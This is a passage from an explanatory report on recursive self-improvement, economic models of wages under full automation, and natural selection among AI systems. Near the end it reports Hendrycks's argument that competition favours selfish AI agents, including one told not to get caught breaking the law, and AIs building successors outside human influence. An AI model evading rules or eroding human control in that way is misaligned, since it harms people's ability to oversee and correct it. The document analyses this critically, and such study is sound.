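times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it already, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

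Experiments use a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products. Nearly all the rest went into experiments. If machines produced ideas a hundred times faster but had no more chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

Better researchers may need fewer experiments, however, because they choose more informative ones and learn more from each. The central question in the dispute is how far skill can replace chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer the answer from how AI companies responded to changes in wages and chip prices. Their results were inconclusive, and it remains unclear whether experiments have to grow as models grow.

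Some improvements also help only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing available for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing unless computing also increases. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. But companies were building ever larger models at the time, so their researchers had little reason to look for improvements that worked at a fixed size.

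AI could also speed up only part of the work and produce a short spurt of progress. If training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, making one free only halves the total cost. Software that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches.

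METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI models could improve on human work in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spent about 16 hours on each 1 per cent gain, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and budgets of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. The easy improvements had already been found, so the test is better evidence of how agents handle the harder ones that remain than of how useful they would be in a new field.

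Better AI can ease a shortage of chips by bringing in revenue and investment that pay for more of them. But this feedback is limited by the pace of construction, which depends on public consent. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim of sustained acceleration is extraordinary and needs unusually strong evidence. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in what computers can do.

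Computer chips are Nicholas Bloom's best-known example of ideas becoming harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), he and his colleagues calculated that each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip by then took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The same history can support the other side. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so *r* for chip density was about 5. Even as ideas become much harder to find, *r* can stay above 1 as long as each improvement adds more to research capacity than to the difficulty of the next step. However, a machine with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much science. As Thorstad points out, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance in chess and weather forecasting.

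Whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In the standard chess rating system, 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much research a system can do. Neither Thorstad's examples nor most of those on the other side measure this.

Knowing that physical limits exist helps little in predicting the next few years unless we know how near they are. Five doublings before a limit would still multiply capability by 32. His demand for strong evidence is a fair response to Good, who said that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a weaker one to a forecaster who gives an explosion a one in five chance and asks governments to prepare for it.

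### What AI companies report

Some direct evidence has come from inside AI companies since 2026. On 17 September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

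Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated closely on more than 90 per cent, but did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that AL5 would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and building, testing and deploying a solution, all without people.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models do the rating, so the index will be too high if Claude overrates its own contribution. The index also measures shares of work, which are a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster. The index is therefore compatible with Anthropic's other finding of September 2026, that there had been no sustained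 twofold acceleration.

OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. An intern doesn't decide what to study, so it falls well short of Good's machine, and the claim again rests on the company's own measurements. Use of such systems has grown. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart that shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But the chart measures cost, and the researchers may have gained much less than the increase suggests.

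Estimates of the gain come mostly from asking people. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such answers can be badly wrong. In a METR experiment with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, also notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It adds that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated, so AL5 would be a poor warning sign.

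Some evidence suggests that models are improving at judgement as well as coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from about half the time for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in a project that people have set up is easier than choosing the project, but it is one of the skills that sceptics expected to remain human longest.

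### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into a test. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research and others only to full automation, as two of them explain in a note (METR, 2026). They ask instead whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

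The answer depends on three quantities:

- the return to research, which is *r* in the model above and which they take to be about 1
- the gain in capability from better algorithms, about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a scale that combines many benchmarks) whenever algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on that index, which nobody has measured properly

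Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three values exceeds 1. Given the first two, one extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The paper roughly estimates the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scored 16 points less. If AI gave researchers no measurable help then and makes them four times as productive now, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.6. In the earlier model, d*R*/d*t* would equal *R*<sup>0.6</sup>, and each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. The product would have reached the threshold if the 16 points had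 made researchers about ten times as productive.

The index rises by roughly equal steps each time computing power multiplies, the pattern Thorstad describes in his objection. Equal steps could still produce an explosion if each increased research by 15 per cent, but on these figures the increase has been smaller.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would lower the product. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the value of a point to be rising. The return to research is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while effort triples, *r* is 2.1, the product is about 1.2, and the acceleration would already sustain itself. But effort has probably grown faster than that recently, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase in six months in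 the share of its research computing used to run coding models.

The evidence suggests that in September 2026 the feedback was real and growing, but probably too weak to sustain itself. Progress could still speed up, because the companies were also adding chips and staff. METR's note calls the calculation very loose and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would automate the research but not necessarily accelerate it, since that would still depend on the value of *r*.

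### Designing things other than AI

The claim that machines will out-design humans covers every kind of machine, but an AI that is good at improving AI might not be good at designing other machines. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities might accelerate without broad ones, because algorithms, like formal proofs, are much quicker to check than engines.

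Machines can already improve on some human designs when the results can be scored automatically. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions are changed further. One of its targets was multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers, an operation that computers perform constantly. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49 when applied twice, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for grids of complex numbers. A month later Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues published a 48-multiplication version that works without complex numbers, so people could still improve on the machine's design.

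AlphaEvolve found a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. It also sped up a component used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent. This cut their total training time by only 1 per cent because the component accounts for a small share of that time, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Gemini models generated the proposed changes, so this was recursive self-improvement in the weak sense.

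Beating the best human design on one problem is a low standard for out-designing people. The machine gets thousands of attempts, and people choose the problem and write the test. Cunningham and colleagues set a more useful standard for research, which is that AI working autonomously must make improvements at least as good as those human researchers make at the same cost. AlphaEvolve did not meet this standard, because engineers had to turn each problem into something a program could score.

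For many products, the hardest part of design is satisfying people who want different things. A bridge has to carry traffic, but it also has to suit residents, a budget committee and an inspector, who may change their minds when they see the drawings. A machine could learn to handle such clients, perhaps more patiently than an engineer. Even then, regulations and slow adoption could keep people in design jobs for years after machines became better at the work.

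## Production without human workers

If machines could do research, design and manufacturing, employers would have much less reason to pay people. Economists have modelled this for decades. Wages collapse in some models and rise faster than ever in others. In most of the models, labour's share, the fraction of all income that people earn by working, shrinks towards zero.

### Complements and substitutes

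Most products require several tasks. A machine that takes over one task replaces the people who did it, but it can also make the people who do the other tasks more valuable. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson gives the example of mass-produced cars, which raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands.

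Suppose a legal report takes an hour of research and an hour of advising the client, and sells for $100, so the lawyer earns $50 an hour. A machine then does the research for $3. If the price stays at $100, the lawyer earns $97 for the remaining hour. The price will probably fall, because each lawyer can now produce twice as many reports, but the lawyer still gains as long as it stays above $53. If a machine later does the advising for $3 too, competition pushes the price of a report down to about $6, and the lawyer's hourly wage, which may have almost doubled, falls to about $3.

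Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, describes the same pattern for a whole economy. He ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do the jobs at the bottom, people do those at the top, and at the border an employer has no reason to prefer either. The wage then follows a simple rule:

wage = value of a machine-hour × human advantage in the border job

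If a machine-hour is worth $3 and a person is 20 times as productive as a machine in the border job, the wage is $60. As machines get cheaper, the border moves to jobs in which people have a larger advantage. If a machine-hour falls to $1 and people are 80 times as productive in the new border job, the wage rises to $80. But if human advantage has a maximum, the border eventually reaches it, and after that wages fall with the value of a machine-hour.

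Rising wages therefore do not rule out a later fall, which might come quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, that human advantage differs threefold between those two points, and that output per person is already growing by 22 per cent a year.

### The wage ceiling

If a machine does for $3 what takes a person an hour, and suppliers can provide as many machines as employers want at that price, competition keeps the hourly wage for that task near $3. An employer who paid people $10 would have higher costs than a rival who used machines. A minimum wage of $10 wouldn't help these workers, because employers would buy machines instead. Workers who can also do something machines can't may still earn more by doing that.

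The cost of the machine includes checking its work. In the earlier example of a large language model, each instance needed about a quarter of a chip after efficiency losses. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the instance costs about 60 cents an hour. If a supervisor paid $60 an hour spends three minutes checking each hour's output, that adds $3. The ceiling would drop sharply once the machine no longer needed supervision.

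A shortage of machines raises the maximum wage that human workers can earn. If chips are scarce and an hour of machine time is worth $200 in its best use, nobody will rent it out for $3 to do clerical work. A clerk whose hour of work saves an hour of machine time could then earn up to $200 an hour.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people will always have something to trade. The principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous, implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the case in which machines are to people as people are to ants. Some economists argue that trade could be worthwhile even then, because a machine that does one job gives up the chance to do another.

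Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or answer 100 letters, while a person can write one report or answer 20 letters. The person is slower at both, but by a smaller margin for letters. If she spends an hour answering 20 letters, she frees 12 minutes of machine time, enough for four reports instead of the one she could have written, so both sides can gain from the exchange.

But no one will pay more for her hour than those 12 minutes of machine time are worth, which is 60 cents at $3 per machine-hour. The principle guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the proceeds will buy food. Hanson compares workers with horses, which carriages made more useful and cars later replaced. Horses were still comparatively good at some jobs after that, but few of those jobs paid for their feed.

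### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson's best-known scenario depends on brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to behave as that person would. He assumes this technology will arrive before anyone can write software of equal ability from scratch.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to make a copy of her, or to lend the copy the money for its own hardware. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. The copy already knows contract law and can start work at once. She keeps agreeing to more copies until pay in contract law has fallen to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Many of the other lawyers would lose their work, and a large share of those remaining would be copies of her.

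Even if most emulated people refused to be copied, wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy, as long as a few agreed and could not conspire to keep wages up. The copies willing to work for least would take over each trade. Hanson expects wages to stop a little above bare survival, because a copy too poor to work well would earn even less. In his book on the scenario, *The Age of Em* (2016), most emulations earn close to subsistence. An ordinary human would find it hard to live on such a wage, since food and housing would probably cost more than a copy's hardware and electricity.

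This result depends on the assumption that emulations can be copied freely. Hanson notes that a family of copies might centrally limit its numbers to keep its prices up, as software companies do. A government could also ban copying, though he expects emulation to go ahead in some other country. A reviewer of the book at Econlib accepts brain emulation for the sake of argument but finds the reasoning from it not rigorous enough.

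His growth model does not require emulations, only machines that can do any human job. Output grows each year at a rate of

*g* = (*a* + *αh* + *γp*)/(1 − *β* − *γ*)

Here *a* is the annual growth of general technology (1 per cent), *h* is annual human population growth (1.5 per cent) and *p* is the annual rate at which computer prices fall (35 per cent, which halves them every two years). The weights of labour, ordinary capital and computers in production are *α* = 0.25, *β* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.02. With these values, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do all the work, labour's weight passes to computers, so *α* becomes 0 and *γ* becomes 0.27. Output then grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months, while wages halve every two years along with computer prices.

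The fall in wages depends on every job being open to machines. Suppose instead that some customers insist on being served by a human, so labour keeps a weight of 0.05. Output then doubles every 27 months, and wages grow with output per person. If labour's weight dropped suddenly from 0.25 to 0.05, wages would fall to a fifth of their old level and take about five and a half years to recover.

Hanson's growth figures depend on his assumptions that anyone can buy any number of machine workers and that new capital is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it. A chip plant takes years to build, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two economies than for predicting a date.

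Hanson also used history to estimate how fast such an economy would grow. Growth sped up about 250-fold when farming replaced hunting, and 60-fold with the Industrial Revolution, when the world economy's doubling time fell from about 900 years to 15. He concluded that after another such change output might double in a week to a month, and *The Age of Em* describes an economy that doubles about once a month. But shortening the 15-year doubling time by the same two factors gives three weeks to three months. Two past transitions are also too few to establish a pattern.

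### Restrepo's economy of compute

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a milder conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that enough compute (computing resources and the energy and machines they control) will be able to do any valuable work, and that compute will grow without limit.

He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as live performance. Output cannot keep growing unless the economy does more bottleneck work, but it can grow while supplementary work stays the same. If people alone did some kind of bottleneck work, their limited numbers would hold back the rest of the economy. Machines therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, including the kinds in which people have a comparative advantage, though people may still work alongside them.

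If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the total amount of compute, *H* is the compute that would be needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Someone whose work would take *x* units of compute to replace earns *Ax*, which is the wage ceiling again. Labour's share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), and it approaches zero as *Q* grows. People who do supplementary work earn less than their ceiling, because otherwise it would pay to automate them too.

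How soon labour's share would fall is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain. With eight billion people, compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold, or 16 to 23 doublings, before labour's share fell to a half. But if replacing a person took only 10¹³ operations a second, the requirement for the language model in the earlier example, an 80-fold increase would be enough, which is between six and seven doublings.

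Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before automation. Any group of workers could in principle set up a zone without the new machines and produce what they used to. In an efficient economy, moving there could not raise total output, so the workers must already be adding at least as much where they are, and competition makes employers pay them for it. Restrepo assumes here that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would also need land and energy, and the owners of machines might outbid the workers for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects the machines to expand those supplies too.

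This explains most of the difference from Hanson. Both models tie wages to the value of the machine time a worker saves. In Hanson's model that value keeps falling, because computers get cheaper and adding more of everything brings diminishing returns. In Restrepo's, an extra unit of compute always ends up producing *A*, however many units there are already. The more land, ores or energy limit production, the weaker Restrepo's guarantee is.

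The guarantee also applies only to total wages. If compute is the scarce factor, automation proceeds gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and each job can be automated only once the right algorithm exists, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when a machine becomes able to do the last task that only people could do.

### Models in which wages keep rising

Wages can rise without limit if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that this is possible even in an economy that could run without workers. Suppose output is *K* + √(*KL*), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Without workers, output is still *K*. As capital per worker rises from 100 units to 10,000, the wage rises from 5 to 50, while labour's share of output falls from 4.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

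The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus built a model with the same property in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which uses "singularity" to mean economic growth that accelerates without limit. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, he holds the number of workers constant, lets machines improve by 10 per cent a year, and sets the elasticity of substitution at 1.25, so when machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, employers use 1.25 per cent more of them relative to labour. In his simulation, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, and wages rise ever faster even though labour's share of income vanishes. With an elasticity below 1, the shortage of workers would hold growth back.

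*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives runaway growth without assuming an elasticity above 1. In its model, production generates data that makes machines more productive, which in turn increases output and data. Eventually the machines are good enough to replace people within each task.

| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Human wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, copied minds | Nobody limits copying | Fall towards the cost of running a copy | Very small for ordinary humans |
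| Hanson, growth model | Unlimited machine workers at falling prices | Fall with computer prices | Approaches zero |
| Hanson, with human-only services | Customers keep paying for human service | Drop, then rise with output per person | Small but stable |
| Restrepo | Compute can replace any work and grows without limit | Settle at the value of the compute saved | Approaches zero |
| Nordhaus | Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Rise ever faster | Approaches zero |

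Two of these assumptions concern what people want and what governments permit, which economic theory can't settle. Restrepo argues, for example, that few parents would refuse a superhuman medical system for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. That may be true of medicine, but people may still want human workers for events such as weddings.

### Whether an economy needs human consumers

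A common objection is that full automation would defeat itself, because people without wages could not buy what the machines made. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) states this problem and offers an answer. Moravec expects robots to take over farming and manufacturing first, while most people make a living by amusing one another. But robots don't buy entertainment, so money would collect in the automated industries. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

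Moravec answers that the owners of the industries would still receive and spend dividends. He doubts that a voting majority would tolerate a small class of hereditary owners, so he expects it to tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He also cites a proposal by James Albus, of the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec's comfortable outcome therefore depends on people keeping their votes and property rights, and on robots having neither. People might lose their political influence once nobody needed their work.

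Hanson agrees that owners could grow rich while wages fell. If output per person rose 30-fold and people received only 5 per cent of it, their average income would still be one and a half times what it is now. But a higher average would not by itself help people who own nothing, and for many people the ability to work is their most valuable asset.

The objection also gives no single company a reason to stop automating. If a company's staff spend 1 per cent of their pay on its products, cutting $1 million in wages costs it $10,000 in sales. Every company can therefore gain from replacing its own staff, even if companies collectively lose customers as a result. Customers also do not have to be wage earners, since companies and governments buy goods too, and an economy that reinvested most of its output in new machines would need few consumers. A sudden loss of wages could still cause a severe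 slump if owners and governments were slow to spend. The slump might delay automation but would not make it impossible.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus also asked whether economic data showed a singularity approaching. A forum discussion of his article, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six tests and his findings:

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
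|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent | It was rising by about half a point a year |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Apart from computers, its cost was falling slowly |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Information capital, such as computers and software, dominates the stock | Its share was rising, but would take over a century |
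| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Four of the tests failed, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100 or later. But his data ended in the mid-2010s, before today's AI systems existed, and extending a trend in a straight line can't predict an acceleration.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates similar tests every month. On 1 July 2026 it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It also warns that positive results would be consistent with AI-driven explosive growth but would not prove that it was coming.

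American productivity is the most disputed indicator. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade, according to Fortune (2026). He based this partly on a revision that cut the year's job gains from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* objects that in the boom of the late 1990s output growth also accelerated, to about 5 per cent a year. It compares the recent figures to those of 2009, when productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell.

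AI probably accounts for only part of the increase in productivity growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of American working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. If the share rose by three percentage points over the whole year, AI would have had to make those additional hours more than 40 per cent more productive to explain the full 1.3-point increase.

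Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. The spending is evidence of what the companies expect, and they could be wrong.

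### Jobs for young workers

Employment data give an earlier warning than national accounts, because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated Stanford's "Canaries" study. They found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

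A rival explanation is remote work. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can also do from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Both explanations predict weak hiring in much the same occupations. Researchers could distinguish between them by checking whether young people's employment also fell in jobs that are exposed to AI but must be done on site, such as reception work. If it did, remote work could not be the whole cause.

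Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, but this finding and the Stanford result can both be true. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work and have none, so it doesn't rise when a graduate who can't find a programming job becomes a sales assistant or stays at university. Wu's finding is evidence against mass joblessness among graduates, but it doesn't show that they are getting the jobs they trained for.

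None of these studies can show what would happen if machines replaced all human workers, because no economy has experienced that. Healthy employment today is compatible with Hanson's model, in which wages rise for a long time before they fall. The gap for young workers could also be temporary, closing as they move into work that machines have made more valuable.

The prices of individual tasks would test the wage ceiling more directly. If customers accept machine translation for instruction manuals, the pay for translating a manual should fall towards the cost of running the machine and checking its output. Translators' total earnings would then show whether work that machines still can't do makes up for the loss.

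## When competition among machines becomes natural selection

Employers who choose the cheapest adequate machine also help decide which machines get copied. If enough employers do this, the traits that sell will spread, and some writers expect that traits nobody wanted will spread with them. Machines could then displace people without any machine planning it, because the machines that gained influence were copied more. Other writers reply that people decide which machines reproduce, so machines will evolve more like domesticated animals than wild ones.

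### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss in *The Selfish Machine?*:

- variation: the members of a population differ from one another
- differences in fitness: some kinds leave more descendants than others
- heredity: descendants resemble their parents in the traits that affect fitness

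AI development easily meets the first condition. Companies and hobbyists run many different models, adapt them with further training, and give them different instructions and tools. Few of these differences arise by chance, because computers copy files almost without error and people make most of the changes deliberately.

Models also differ in fitness, since operators run some on many machines and derive new versions from them, while retiring others. The difference comes partly from the models' own traits, such as accuracy, and partly from their owners' money and marketing, but only the part due to traits can make the models better adapted.

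Heredity holds less strictly. A model adapted from another keeps most of the original's weights, and a new set of instructions often begins as an edited copy of an old one. But engineers also redesign systems from scratch and borrow ideas from rivals, so a system may resemble a competitor more than its own predecessor. Heredity can also be too strict, as when Hintze's software lineages stopped evolving because they copied themselves exactly.

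Lewontin's conditions can be met whether or not someone chooses the traits, so a breeder's pigeons meet them as fully as wild pigeons do. The stricter definition of natural selection excludes breeding because it requires that nobody choose the traits. AI development clearly meets Lewontin's conditions, and the dispute is over how close it comes to meeting the stricter definition.

### The Price equation

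The geneticist George Price devised an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population. In the form that Harris (2026) derives in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*) + E<sub>*w*</sub>(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z* is any measurable trait, *w* is fitness, and a bar marks a population average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, *z*′ is the average trait of a parent's offspring. The term is the average difference between offspring and parents, weighted by how many offspring each parent leaves.

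Suppose a lineage with a fitness of 1.2 makes up 1 per cent of a population, and the rest has a fitness of 1.0. Let *z* be 1 for members of the lineage and 0 for all others, so *z̄* is the lineage's share. If all copies are exact, the second term is zero. The first term is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1.002, or about 0.002, so the share rises from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent in one generation.

The ratio of the lineage's members to non-members starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 every generation. The lineage reaches half the population when 1.2<sup>*t*</sup> = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.2, or about 25 generations. After 50 generations its share is about 99 per cent. Fifty generations would take more than a thousand years for people, about 17 years for models with a new version every four months, and about two days for agents whose instructions changed every hour.

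The second term can cancel this advantage. If more than one in six of the lineage's offspring lack the trait that makes it fitter, each member leaves on average fewer than one successor with the trait (at exactly one in six, 1.2 × 5/6 = 1), and the trait dies out. Frequent redesign from scratch can therefore stop selection from accumulating traits.

### A market of twenty agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment with AI agents to meet all the conditions, described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run began with 20 agents built on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

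An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other it paid 1 unit for each token it wrote. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt. For each replacement, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the rules or their own results, and they had no memory, so they could not have planned for success.

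In the market that fined mistakes, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over ten runs. In the market that charged for tokens but did not fine mistakes, average use fell from 309 to 160 tokens per answer, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Agents that write out fewer steps also make more mistakes, so selection for short answers also lowered accuracy. Biologists call characteristics linked in this way correlated traits.

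Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose there too, from 38 to 67 per cent, which suggests that Claude may tend to write prompts that encourage more careful work. The change was not statistically significant, but it shows why such studies need a control, since without one the whole rise to 94 per cent would have looked like the result of selection.

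These changes took far fewer than 25 generations. The token market replaced about two agents a round, enough to turn over the population two and a half times. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder. Selection was fast because the differences in fitness were very large. An agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth round.

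The experiment shows that competition can produce a bad trait that nobody rewarded, in agents that were not trying to compete. But the trait was inaccuracy, not a desire for power. People also designed the market, chose the model and supplied the copies, so the process was closer to careless breeding than to evolution in the wild.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the best-known case that such competition will end badly. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues from two premises:

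1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition among companies and among countries weakens safety measures.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks adds that selfish agents more intelligent than people could cause humanity to lose control of its future. In a later course, *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), he goes further and calls some misalignment inevitable given natural selection.

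To support the first premise, he describes one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it can do everything the first can and more. It will therefore tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions also lose business to those that delegate them to AI. Building an altruistic system doesn't stop this process, because someone else will build a less altruistic one that outcompetes it.

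The second premise comes from biology. Organisms help one another mostly when they are related or can expect something in return. Hendrycks expects neither condition to protect people from machines that surpass them.

His definition of selfishness is broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense. An AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs is selfish in this sense, even if it does exactly what its users ask. This makes the second premise easier to accept but weakens the conclusion, because machines that are selfish in this sense might reduce human control without resisting an order.

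Hendrycks also expects AIs eventually to develop their own successors by copying and editing their own code as fast as the hardware allows, which would leave people with less influence over each new generation. Millions or billions of AI generations could then pass in one human lifetime. A billion generations in 80 years would last about two and a half seconds each. Most useful traits need more time than that, because selection can't act on a difference in fitness until the difference shows. An agent that plans advertising campaigns, for example, can't outcompete its rivals until the campaigns have run. Very short generations are plausible only for traits that a quick automatic test can measure.

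The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who warn of catastrophe from AI to write down a formal model. Hendrycks's argument shows why that would help, since whether selfish agents win depends on how much an agent gains by breaking rules, how often it gets caught, and what happens to it then. A verbal argument can leave all of these unstated.

### Domesticated and feral AI

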